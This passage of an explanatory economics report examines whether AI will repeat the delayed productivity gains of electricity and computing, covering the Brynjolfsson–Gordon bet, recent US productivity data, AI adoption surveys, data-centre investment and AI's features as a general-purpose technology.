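Two findings would count against the J-curve as an account of AI. The first would be weak measured growth after firms stop increasing their spending on redesign, which cannot keep accelerating for ever. Under the J-curve formula, measured growth should then exceed true growth, so if measured growth were still weak, true growth would be weaker still and the hidden gains would not exist. The second would be that the firms that started earliest did not benefit first. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the gains from firms' investments in computers peaked after about seven years. On that schedule, firms that reorganised around generative AI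 in 2023 or 2024 should be well ahead of similar firms by about 2030.

The upturn may also never come. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* cites evidence that most attempts by firms to transform themselves around a technology of this scale fail, and that declines at some established firms offset improvements at others.

### The bet on the 2020s

The main rival to the J-curve was the view that no delayed boom was coming. In a research brief for MIT, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarised it as the belief that the productivity boom before 2004 had been a one-time gain from installing computers, and that growth was returning to its modest long-run trend. They associated this view mainly with Robert Gordon. The two sides expected different growth rates for the 2020s, so Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet $400 on the outcome and registered the bet on the website Long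 Bets.

Brynjolfsson wins his bet with Gordon if output per hour in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a blog post on the bet, reports Gordon's point that growth averaged only 1.1 per cent a year in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60 per cent. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) adds that Gordon expected the pandemic to help a little by pushing firms to digitise.

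The latest official figures put Brynjolfsson ahead:

1. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in March, average growth from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the fourth quarter of 2025 is 2.2 per cent a year, which compounds to 13.9 per cent.
2. Later that month the bureau cut growth in the last of those quarters from an annual rate of 2.8 per cent to 1.8, which lowers the total to about 13.7 per cent.
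3. Output per hour then rose 2.1 per cent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, by the figures in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That takes the total to about 15.5 per cent, or 2.2 per cent a year over six and three-quarter years.
4. Growth of 1.8 per cent a year for ten years comes to 19.5 per cent. Output per hour therefore has to rise by another 3.5 per cent by the end of 2029, which is about 1.05 per cent a year.

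If productivity growth falls back to the 1.1 per cent of the 2010s, Brynjolfsson will win narrowly. At the 2007–19 rate of 1.5 per cent, the ten-year average would be 1.9 per cent. Gordon's best chance is a year in which productivity falls. If output per hour fell by 1.5 per cent in one of the remaining years, as it did in 2022, it would have to grow by about 2.2 per cent a year in the others for Brynjolfsson to win.

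Revisions could also affect the result. Before the March release, the bureau's average since 2019 was 2.0 per cent. If new data brought it back down to that, Brynjolfsson would need about 1.4 per cent a year from now on to win. The bureau's headline series also includes government enterprises, such as the post office, which the bet's wording leaves out, but they are too small to change the average much. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66 per cent chance of winning, and his chances look better than that now.

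The bet is a good model for forecasters because it has a specific measure, threshold and end date. But its terms don't include AI, so Brynjolfsson could win because of remote work, a shortage of workers or new businesses founded during the pandemic. A win wouldn't by itself show that the J-curve was right.

### How much of the pickup is AI?

The table gives annual growth in American output per hour over the decade. The 2020 figure, which includes farming, is an earlier estimate from the World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022), and the others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

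| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Year to third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 2.1% | −1.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The jump in productivity in 2020 counts towards the bet, but it came more than two years before ChatGPT. Lockdowns closed restaurants and hotels, where output per hour is low, which raised the average among people still at work. The fall in 2022 was partly the same effect in reverse, so leaving out only 2020 understates growth, giving an average of 1.5 per cent for 2021–25, no better than in 2007–19. Growth averaged about 1.6 per cent in 2020–22, close to the old trend, and 2.4 per cent in 2023–25.

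The faster growth therefore coincides with generative AI, but growth was highest in 2024, when hardly any firms were using it. Goldman Sachs still put the share of American companies using generative AI at about 6 per cent in early 2025. Growth in 2024 was 1.5 percentage points above the 2007–19 rate. For AI to account for half of that difference, the firms using it, if they were of average size, would have had to raise their output per hour by more than 12 per cent in one year. Brynjolfsson's own research found gains of up to 34 per cent among customer-service agents, but they make up a small part of most companies' staff.

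Carollo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in mid-2026. They judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth was still small, and that the recent pickup probably reflected factors that predated generative AI's spread. They expect AI's effects to be large and persistent eventually, partly because it meets the three criteria for a general-purpose technology. This forecast also relies on analogy and gives no date.

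AI's clearest effect so far is on investment. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres and their chips has climbed sharply. Higher prices for memory chips and software have raised headline inflation. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes indicators for judging when AI's effects spread beyond investment. It also notes that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, while figures on output and jobs show limited signs of a broad transformation.

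The evidence inside particular firms and industries is more encouraging:

- Goldman's own analysts found gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful link with productivity across the economy, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*.
- Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms. Adoption was widespread but shallow, and the gains that executives perceived were larger than those in the measured data.
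- The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, found in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that AI raised productivity in its main model. The result was weaker when the bureau made different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

Brynjolfsson reads the figures more optimistically. Fortune (2026) reports that in a February article for the *Financial Times* he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, and argued that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". The official figure, published a few weeks later, was 2.2 per cent, and the bureau soon lowered it to 2.1, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. His estimate had relied on weak job growth and on early signs that GDP was growing at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth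 quarter. The bureau's final estimate of growth in business output for that quarter was 1.5 per cent.

A harvest in 2025 also fits badly with the J-curve. By the formula, the overstated phase begins when firms stop increasing their uncounted investment, yet most firms had barely begun to reorganise around generative AI. According to the blog post on the bet, Daniel Rock, another of the J-curve's inventors, thinks the productivity statistics are now picking up the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too young to appear in them. He may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because a good year can be taken to confirm it for machine learning, while a bad year is not evidence against it for generative AI.

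US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This most recent quarter doesn't settle the argument, because single quarters are unreliable. The bureau revised its figure for the last quarter of 2025 by a percentage point within three weeks.

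### Which forecasts can already be scored?

In 2017, *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson in MIT Sloan Management Review, objected to a cut in the Congressional Budget Office's ten-year forecast of productivity growth. The office had just lowered it from 1.8 to 1.5 per cent a year, and the article argued that the recent slowdown was "no reason to downgrade prospects". The article was right, since growth has averaged 2.2 per cent since 2019. But it was right mainly because past growth is a weak guide to future growth, and that argument doesn't depend on a comparison with electricity.

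| Forecast | When it can be scored | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth was no reason to expect slow growth (2017) | Now | Right |
| Brynjolfsson's side of the bet | Early 2030 | Ahead |
| PwC and McKinsey, world GDP in 2030 | 2031 | Nearly out of reach |
| Aghion and Bunel, 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | 2034 | Below the range so far |
| Acemoglu, 0.07 points a year | 2034 | Consistent with the data, but too small to detect |
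| Goldman Sachs, 1.5 points a year | Ten years after wide adoption | Clock not started |
| Hanson, decades of delay | No date | Consistent with the data |

McKinsey's forecast could still come true, but only barely. If AI has added almost nothing to world output so far, it would have to add about 3.8 percentage points a year to growth from 2027 to 2030, more than doubling the world economy's recent growth rate. PwC's forecast would need about 3.3 points. Some economists think AI could eventually raise growth by that much or more, but neither forecast assumed such an abrupt increase. Even in 2031, judging the forecasts will require estimating what world GDP would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

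Growth was 2.1 per cent in 2025 and in the latest year, 0.6 points above the 2007–19 rate. Even on the generous assumption that AI caused all of the improvement, this is a little under Aghion and Bunel's lower figure. Two years of a ten-year forecast prove little, since the effect of a spreading technology should start small.

Acemoglu's forecast is the hardest to prove too high, because no statistic can distinguish 0.07 points a year from zero when ordinary revisions are several times larger. The data can refute it only if the gains turn out to be large. TFP figures also take a long time to arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 in November 2026, so industry figures for 2026 probably will not appear until late 2027.

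Goldman's forecast has no start date, but Joseph Briggs, one of the bank's economists, told Marketplace in March 2025 that AI would take a couple of years to show up in federal productivity data. If official figures show no effect by the end of 2027, he will have been too optimistic about timing, but that would not disprove the bank's estimate of the effect's eventual size.

### Can a forecast of "wait longer" fail?

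Hanson's forecast can be proved wrong. He named GDP growth and workforce participation as the statistics to check, and a clear effect of AI on either within the next ten years would refute him. His precedents are less uniform than his title suggests. He recalls economists who warned in the late 1990s that the internet would take longer than enthusiasts believed. They were right about online shopping, but productivity growth had sped up within four years of the web's opening to the public. Cheaper computers explain much of that increase. Brynjolfsson expects AI to deliver benefits much faster than electricity did because it requires no special equipment or skills. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes far more than an internet connection and a machine that understands plain language.

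A boom would support the J-curve, but without a deadline a slump wouldn't count against it, because a defender can always choose a longer lag or a later start. Computing's lag of about 25 years, counted from the breakthrough in deep learning in 2012, puts the boom in 2037. Electricity's lag of 40 years, counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, puts it in 2062, so a defender could go on explaining away weak growth for another 35 years.

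It would be fairer to base the deadline for judging the J-curve on how widely AI is used than on a calendar date. In the formula behind the dynamo comparison, productivity growth peaks soon after half of production has switched to the new method. A defender of the J-curve could define today what would count as half of production using AI, and agree to concede if output per hour were still growing at about 1.5 per cent a year five years after that point.

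Even this test could mislead, because AI might add a good deal to growth while other sources of growth weakened, as happened with computers between 1974 and 1990. Growth accounting can correct for that, but it requires figures on investment in AI and its returns, and the American national accounts still have no separate entry for AI.

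## Is AI spreading faster than electricity, computers or the internet did?

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up electricity or the computer, and faster than the internet if adoption is measured from ChatGPT's release in 2022. About 45 per cent of American workers used it for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Most of them use it lightly, so it assisted only about 6 per cent of working hours. Only about a quarter of firms use AI. Faster adoption shortens the delay before productivity rises only if firms also reorganise faster, and reorganisation was the slow step with electricity.

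### People and workers

Bick, Blandin and Deming designed the survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) to compare AI with the personal computer. In 1984 the Census Bureau had asked American workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. In August and November 2024, the economists surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 and asked those with jobs almost the same question about generative AI.

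One comparison dates each technology from its first mass-market product, taking these to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. Two years after ChatGPT, 27 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 25 per cent who used a computer three years after the IBM PC. The gap was much wider outside work, at 34 per cent for AI and 5 per cent for computers. A family had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer at home, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned.

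The early users were also similar. Graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use either technology, and workers over 50 used both less. The one clear difference was that women were more likely than men to use computers, because so many secretaries used them, while men were more likely to use AI.

AI has since spread faster at work than the computer did. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of workers using AI at 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT was released. Computers reached 46 per cent of workers only in 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC came out, according to figures collected in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026).

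*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a companion series that also counts use at home, puts adoption at 61.8 per cent of working-age adults. The internet took about seven years to reach 60 per cent. Electricity spread far more slowly, and the share of American homes with electric service did not pass 40 per cent until the early 1920s.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because estimates for the same period differ by several points. The first published figure for use at work was 27 per cent, but the quarterly series gives 33 and 31 per cent for the two quarters the original survey covered.

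### Firms

The U.S. Census Bureau asks American businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent said they used AI, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to use it within six months. Esposito and Zhang report that the share using it had reached 24 per cent by October, slightly more than firms had expected.

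Part of the growth comes from a change in the survey question. Until late 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 10 per cent in October 2025. The question has since covered AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, April 2026). In the first answers to the new question, the share was 17 per cent, seven points higher than about a month earlier.

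A much larger share of workers than of firms appears to use AI, but about half of the gap arises because most firms are tiny. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some of the rest of the gap probably comes from people using AI without their employer's involvement. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, head of the online storage company Box, recalling that in the early 2010s employees frustrated with their firms' software brought in his product themselves.

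Comparing firms across technologies is harder, because nobody asked firms the same question about electricity or computers. Esposito and Zhang compare AI's 24 per cent with two older figures. A quarter of workers used computers seven years after the first mass-market machines, and electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara Falls plant began sending electricity to Buffalo. These are shares of workers and horsepower, not firms, so they cannot show whether firms have adopted AI faster.

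### The choice of start date

Bick and colleagues chose their start dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the year of each technology's first mass-market product. They acknowledge that three popular personal computers went on sale in 1977, and that starting from that year would make the computer's spread look slower.

Esposito and Zhang start in 1977, and also move AI's start back, to February 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Counting from these dates, AI reached 45 per cent of workers in its seventh year, while the internet had reached 42 per cent in its sixth. AI therefore seems to have spread among workers about as fast as the internet did.

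Other start dates are defensible. A workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research in 1956. The breakthrough in deep learning came in 2012, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. The table shows how many years each technology took to reach just under half of American workers (45 per cent for AI, 46 for computers and 42 for the internet), counting from starting events that are as similar as possible.

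| Start of the clock | AI | Computers | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field begins | 70 years, from 1956 | 41 years, from 1952 | 32 years, from 1969 |
| Technical breakthrough | 14 years, from 2012, or 9, from 2017 | 22 years, from 1971 | 10 years, from 1991 |
| First usable product | 7 years, from 2019 | 16 years, from 1977 | 6 years, from 1995 |
| Mass-market product | 3½ years, from 2022 | 12 years, from 1981 | 6 years, from 1995 |

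AI spread the slowest of the three technologies if we count from 1956 and the fastest if we count from 2022. Only its lead over the computer holds for most choices of starting date. The 70-year figure makes AI's spread look slower than it was, because the surveys count only generative AI, and people had already used older kinds, such as spam filters, for years.

The mass-market date is the fairest starting point for judging how quickly people take up a product they can buy. It is a poor one for forecasting productivity, because economic historians usually measure the lag from a technical breakthrough such as the microprocessor. Counting AI from ChatGPT and computing from the microprocessor means comparing 3½ years with 22, and much of that difference comes from the choice of dates.

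### Two centuries of shorter lags

The spread of new technologies was speeding up long before AI. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

Records of a technology's first use in each country are often missing, so researchers inferred the date from the shape of later growth. Use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country still on the steep part probably started recently. This method dates the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. It gave precise and plausible dates in about two-thirds of cases.

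In an earlier version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that for each decade later a technology was invented, it took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began well before the digital age. They noted that it can't continue forever. At that rate, the lag would fall from 14 years for the personal computer to zero for anything invented after about 2005.

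Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and fitted a trend that never reaches zero:

$$\ln(\text{lag})=4.35-0.0111\times(\text{year of invention}-1820)$$

By this equation, the lag halves for every 62 years later that a technology was invented. It predicts about 39 years for a technology invented in 1882, such as the electric power station, and about 8 years for one invented in 2022. The estimated averages for individual technologies can be far from the trend. Electricity took 49 years, the telephone 51, the car 39, the personal computer 14 and the internet 6. But solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell in 1954. The electric car took 37, even though Fink and colleagues count from a 1973 General Motors prototype and not from the electric cars that people drove around 1900. A recent technology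 can still spread slowly if it is expensive or needs new infrastructure.

These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, and the average country is much poorer than the United States. They are a poor guide to how thoroughly people use the technology after that. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* that arrival times in rich and poor countries had converged over two centuries while intensity of use had diverged. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. Newer mobile networks are an exception, but their data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

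AI has followed the older pattern so far. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found people using Anthropic's chatbot Claude in more than 150 countries. Use per working-age person was about 4.6 times the world average in Singapore and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Both countries had access to the technology within a few years of its invention, but their use per person differed more than twentyfold. These figures cover only Claude, and use of other companies' products may be more evenly spread.

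### First use and intensive use

The same distinction applies within the United States. First use counts everyone who has taken up a technology, and intensive use measures how much of the work it does. The two can be very far apart:

- 45.2 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026.
- 39.2 per cent had used it in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*
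- It assisted 6.3 per cent of all working hours, up from 4.1 per cent in 2024.
- Workers estimated that it saved 2.2 per cent of all working hours, up from 1.6 per cent.

The figure for work hours assisted by generative AI is approximate because workers choose from broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour a day (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). The published number is the midpoint between the lower and upper limits calculated from their answers. In the original 2024 survey, those limits were 1 and 5 per cent.

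Survey data on occupations and tasks also suggest that AI use is broad but light. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used AI, but the share passed 70 per cent in only one occupation in six and for no single task. People doing nearly identical work often differed in whether they used AI at all.

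People may come to use AI for more tasks without any action by their employers. Those who had used AI for longer applied it to more tasks, and those whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. The researchers suggest that learning to use AI takes effort once, after which each extra use takes little. The evidence is consistent with this, but enthusiasts starting earlier and using AI for more tasks could also explain it.

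Economic historians usually measure electricity by intensive use, as a share of factory horsepower, so the fair comparison for AI is the share of working hours spent using it. That share is 6.3 per cent, close to the roughly 5 per cent of factory power that electricity supplied in 1899. Electricity took 17 years to reach that level after Pearl Street opened, and AI took about half as long after the transformer model was introduced. AI's lead is much smaller on this measure than when measured by the share of people who have tried it.

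The hours saved also give a rough upper limit on AI's effect on productivity so far. Bick and colleagues' original paper calculated that saving 1.4 per cent of hours could raise productivity by about 1.1 per cent. By that ratio, the increase in time saved from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of hours would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 2024. This assumes that workers estimate the time they save correctly and use it to produce more. If they take longer breaks instead, the official figures will show a smaller gain.

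### Money going into data centres

Investment is another measure of speed. Esposito and Zhang cite Stanford University's estimate that private investment in American AI companies rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, or from about 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of GDP. The estimate covers money raised by AI companies rather than spending on buildings and chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, most of it on data centres. This equals about 1.3 per cent of American GDP, although they spent part of it abroad. The two sums overlap because AI companies use much of the money they raise to rent computers from these same firms.

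Earlier build-outs compare as follows, though the figures are rough and cover different things:

| Build-out | Spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | £44 million in one year | About 7 per cent |
| American power companies, mid-1920s | Roughly $1 billion a year | About 1 per cent a year |
| American long-distance telecoms, late 1990s | About $100 billion over several years | About 1 per cent in total |
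| AI data centres, 2025 | About $400 billion in one year | About 1.3 per cent |

The data-centre boom is thus already larger than the long-distance telecoms boom, and probably somewhat larger than the expansion of electricity supply, but far smaller than the railway mania. The electricity figure leaves out what factories spent on motors and households on wiring, and the telecoms figure leaves out local and mobile networks. Carollo and colleagues expect spending on data centres to rise further as companies build the centres they have announced.

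A large build-out does not guarantee early gains, as the unused fibre-optic cable of 2002 showed. Data centres also have less time to pay off than British railways, whose owners could wait decades for traffic to fill their lines. If AI chips lose value at the 30 per cent a year that Oliner and Sichel assumed for personal computers, chips bought in 2025 will have lost more than 80 per cent of their value by 2030. Investors therefore need revenue long before AI would raise productivity if the lag were as long as electricity's.

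### What faster adoption means for the productivity lag

Electricity and computing both began to raise productivity growth sharply when they were about halfway through their spread. Electric motors came to supply more than half of American factory horsepower around 1919, just as the manufacturing boom began. The share of workers using computers rose from 46 per cent in 1993 to 56 per cent in 2003, so it was roughly half when the boom of 1995 started. Goldman Sachs used a similar rule in its AI forecast.

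The forecast date for AI to reach 50 per cent depends heavily on which share a forecaster uses. The table assumes that each share follows an S-shaped curve towards 100 per cent at its recent pace.

| Measure | Latest share | Share when the recent period began | Reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI | 45.2 per cent, second quarter of 2026 | 35.1 per cent, a year earlier | Late 2026 |
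| Firms that use AI | 24 per cent, October 2026 | 17 per cent, November 2025 | 2029 |
| Working hours that generative AI assists | 6.3 per cent, second quarter of 2026 | 4.1 per cent, 2024 | About 2036 |

Forecasters would expect a boom to begin almost at once if they used computing's measure, and about ten years later if they used electricity's. The date based on hours is the least certain because it extrapolates a decade ahead from less than two years of growth. It also depends on the maximum share of working hours that AI could ever assist. If that were half, AI would reach the halfway point of its spread, a quarter of all hours, in about 2033.

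Working hours are a better guide than the number of users, because the formula behind the dynamo comparison depends on how much of production has switched to the new method. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft one email a week counts as a user, but hardly any of that person's work has switched. Even measured by hours, AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Electricity's share of factory power took about 32 years to climb from 1 to 54 per cent. At its recent pace, AI's share of working hours would make the same climb in about 18 years, which is a reason to expect a shorter lag, though still a long one.

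Even that calculation assumes that each hour of AI-assisted work brings its full gain immediately, which was not true of electric motors. A firm whose staff use AI to speed up their old tasks may be at the same stage as factories that bought motors but kept their shafts. Current surveys can't distinguish such a firm from one that has redesigned its work, because they cover whether people use AI and for how long, but not how the work has changed.

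The internet also shows that quick adoption does not always bring a long boom. The share of workers using it at work rose from 16 per cent in 1997 to 42 per cent in 2001, about as fast as AI's share has risen. American productivity growth slowed after 2004, while companies were still learning to sell online.

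## Which features of AI fit the earlier technologies, and which do not?

AI shares four features with steam, electricity and computing. People in many industries use it, it keeps improving, it prompts further inventions, and firms have to reorganise to get the most from it. Most of the differences suggest that a forecast based on electricity's history would put AI's gains too late or too low. The main exception is that people have to check AI's work, which suggests later or smaller gains.

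| Feature | How AI compares with the earlier technologies | Effect on a forecast copied from them |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Most industries try it, but a few occupations use it most | Smaller gains until use evens out |
| Steady improvement | Probably faster | Earlier gains |
| Spin-off inventions | Plentiful, but mostly software for using AI | Little change so far |
| Complementary investment | Just as necessary | No change |
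| Delivery | Reaches people through devices and networks they already have | Slightly earlier gains |
| Work with little supervision | Can do some of the reorganising itself | Earlier gains |
| Range of mental work | Much wider, but people must check the results | Larger gains where checking is cheap, smaller or later ones elsewhere |
| Use in research | May do much more of the research itself | Larger gains, perhaps much later |

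### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Baily and colleagues use the light bulb as an example of a technology that brings a one-off gain, and the dynamo as an example of one that brings a series of overlapping gains. Their third example is the compound microscope, which adds almost nothing to output directly but lets researchers discover more for the same effort. Economists call such a tool an invention of a method of invention. It should raise the growth rate for as long as researchers use it, unless new ideas become harder to find.

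A made-up example shows how the three differ. Suppose a light bulb raises output per hour by 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten years. A dynamo does the same, and also prompts a new invention of equal size every five years. A microscope has no direct effect, but it speeds up research enough to raise annual growth from 1 to 1.2 per cent. The table gives the total gain in output per hour, ignoring compounding.

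| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Dynamo | 7.5% | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| Microscope | 2% | 4% | 8% |

The light bulb and the dynamo have identical records for the first five years. The microscope takes 25 years to catch up with the light bulb, so a forecaster who judged all three after ten years would think the microscope the least useful.

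Baily and colleagues think generative AI is both a "dynamo", which prompts further inventions, and a "microscope", which makes research more productive. In 2025 they called the evidence for this "substantial", but the journal version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), calls it "suggestive". The more cautious word is better, because an invention's class depends on what people later build around it. Even the light bulb, their example of an invention whose boost to productivity growth fades once it is widely adopted, led companies to build central power stations to meet the demand for electric light.

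### Wide use, concentrated in a few occupations

AI use has so far been concentrated in a few occupations, a pattern closer to steam's than to electricity's. Mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of Britain's steam power in 1870, whereas all fifteen branches of American manufacturing adopted electricity at about the same time. Baily and colleagues used Anthropic's records of millions of conversations with Claude to compare each occupation's share of requests with its share of American jobs. Computing and mathematical occupations had 3.4 per cent of the jobs but accounted for 37.2 per cent of the requests. Scientists' share of requests was about seven times their share of jobs. Occupations with nearly nine in ten American jobs accounted for less than a third of requests.

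These records cover early 2025 and one company's product, which is especially popular with programmers. But job advertisements show a similar pattern. In May 2026, 31 per cent of advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors.

Baily and colleagues also find that large corporations use AI far more than small firms do. McKinsey, whose sample includes many large corporations, reported late in 2025 that 88 per cent of firms used AI, about five times the Census Bureau's figure.

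While AI use is concentrated in a few occupations, its effect on national growth is limited even if the gains there are large. If AI raised output per hour by 30 per cent in computing occupations and nowhere else, national output per hour would rise once, by about 1 per cent, or somewhat more because those workers are well paid. A forecaster who expects AI to match electricity is therefore assuming it will spread well beyond its present heavy users. It could, because language models can help with some tasks in most jobs, whereas steam engines were never much use to farmers or shopkeepers.

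### How fast AI improves

AI clearly meets the second criterion for a general-purpose technology, continued improvement, which Baily and colleagues find the easiest of the three to establish. They distinguish improvement that comes from using more resources, as early progress largely did, from gains in productivity. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. A bigger model that costs proportionately more to build does not raise productivity in the economist's sense, which requires getting the same performance from fewer resources.

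Baily and colleagues also find large falls in the cost of computing and of training AI models. In 2007 a $349 Nvidia graphics chip could perform 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and in 2024 a $299 chip could perform 15.1 trillion. The price of one trillion calculations a second fell from $1,163 to $20, or about 21 per cent a year. (They give 24 per cent, the logarithmic rate.) Better algorithms also halved the cost of training a model of a given size roughly every eight months through 2024, a fall of about 65 per cent a year. Together the two trends cut the cost of training by about 72 per cent a year.

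The price of electricity fell by 10 per cent a year at its fastest, and that of microprocessors by about 50 per cent a year in the late 1990s, so the price of AI's chips is not falling unusually fast. AI stands out because its software is also improving quickly.

Faster improvement in AI should bring the gains sooner, as cheap chips did in 1995. But the computing boom ended in 2004 while chips were still improving quickly, so rapid progress does not guarantee a long boom. Rapid progress can also delay investment, because firms that expect better systems soon have a reason to wait. A firm that redesigned its customer service around the chatbots of 2023 may have had to start again when better systems arrived. Factory owners in 1920 had less reason to wait, because an electric motor bought that year was unlikely to be obsolete two years later.

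### Spin-offs and reorganisation

Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as a spin-off invention. Before its release in November 2022, people could use OpenAI's language models only by writing a program or visiting a website meant for developers. ChatGPT's conversation window let anyone use the same kind of model. Later spin-offs include assistants built into office software and tools that connect AI models to robots.

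Most of these spin-offs make AI easier to use, as sockets and switches did for electricity. Putting a motor on every machine in a factory was a different sort of spin-off because it changed how people made things. AI has fewer examples of that kind. In one, product designers told interviewers that their work had shifted from drawing single designs to setting the specifications for a system that generates many valid ones. Such cases deserve the most attention because most of electricity's gains came from reorganising factories, not from better sockets.

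Firms have been slow to make such changes before. Machine learning, the older kind of AI that finds patterns in data, spread first among companies that had been digital from the start. Amazon was using it to forecast demand in 2009 and Google to rank search results in 2011, but it began to spread among other firms only around 2018. Timothy Bresnahan, one of the two economists who defined general-purpose technologies, observed that the early adopters were the firms that needed to change least.

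Generative AI seems to face the same obstacle, the need for firms to reorganise. More than 80 per cent of the firms using it told McKinsey in 2025 that it had no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Baily and colleagues list the need to reorganise among five factors that could reduce or delay AI's contribution to productivity. They point out that the transistor and the basic principles of computer design existed by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came some fifty years later.

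Another of their headwinds could make generative AI's contribution hard to see in the statistics. Machine learning and other digital technologies already contribute to American productivity growth, but their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would then have to replace it just to keep growth steady, much as computers kept weak growth before 1995 from being weaker.

### Delivery through devices people already own

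A new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day its maker releases it, because it does not have to wait for wires, motors or home computers to be installed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* and a later guide to it that instant delivery matters less than it seems. They distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which depends on who uses it, for how long and for what. When OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, ChatGPT's users had to select them from a menu. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

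They also explain why AI feels as if it is arriving faster than the internet did. A family in the 1990s might hear about the internet, try it at work and buy a computer once the price fell. By then they would have had enough practice to know roughly what the internet was for. People now have to decide about each new AI capability as soon as they hear of it, and most of the time they decide against using it.

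They conclude that instant delivery has probably made diffusion slightly faster. This fits the history of factory electrification. Connecting a mill to the electricity supply was an obstacle until rates fell in 1914–17, but rebuilding the mill took longer. Removing the first obstacle brings the gains forward only by the time it would have taken to overcome it.

### Systems that can do some of the reorganising

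Engineers had to redesign factories to use the dynamo, and programmers and managers had to do the equivalent for computers. AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and use other software along the way, could do some of this work themselves. Baily and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads, edits and restructures a program's files and runs the tests, whereas earlier assistants only suggested individual lines. Much of the cost of adopting AI is software work of this kind, such as replacing old systems and connecting databases that were not designed to share data.

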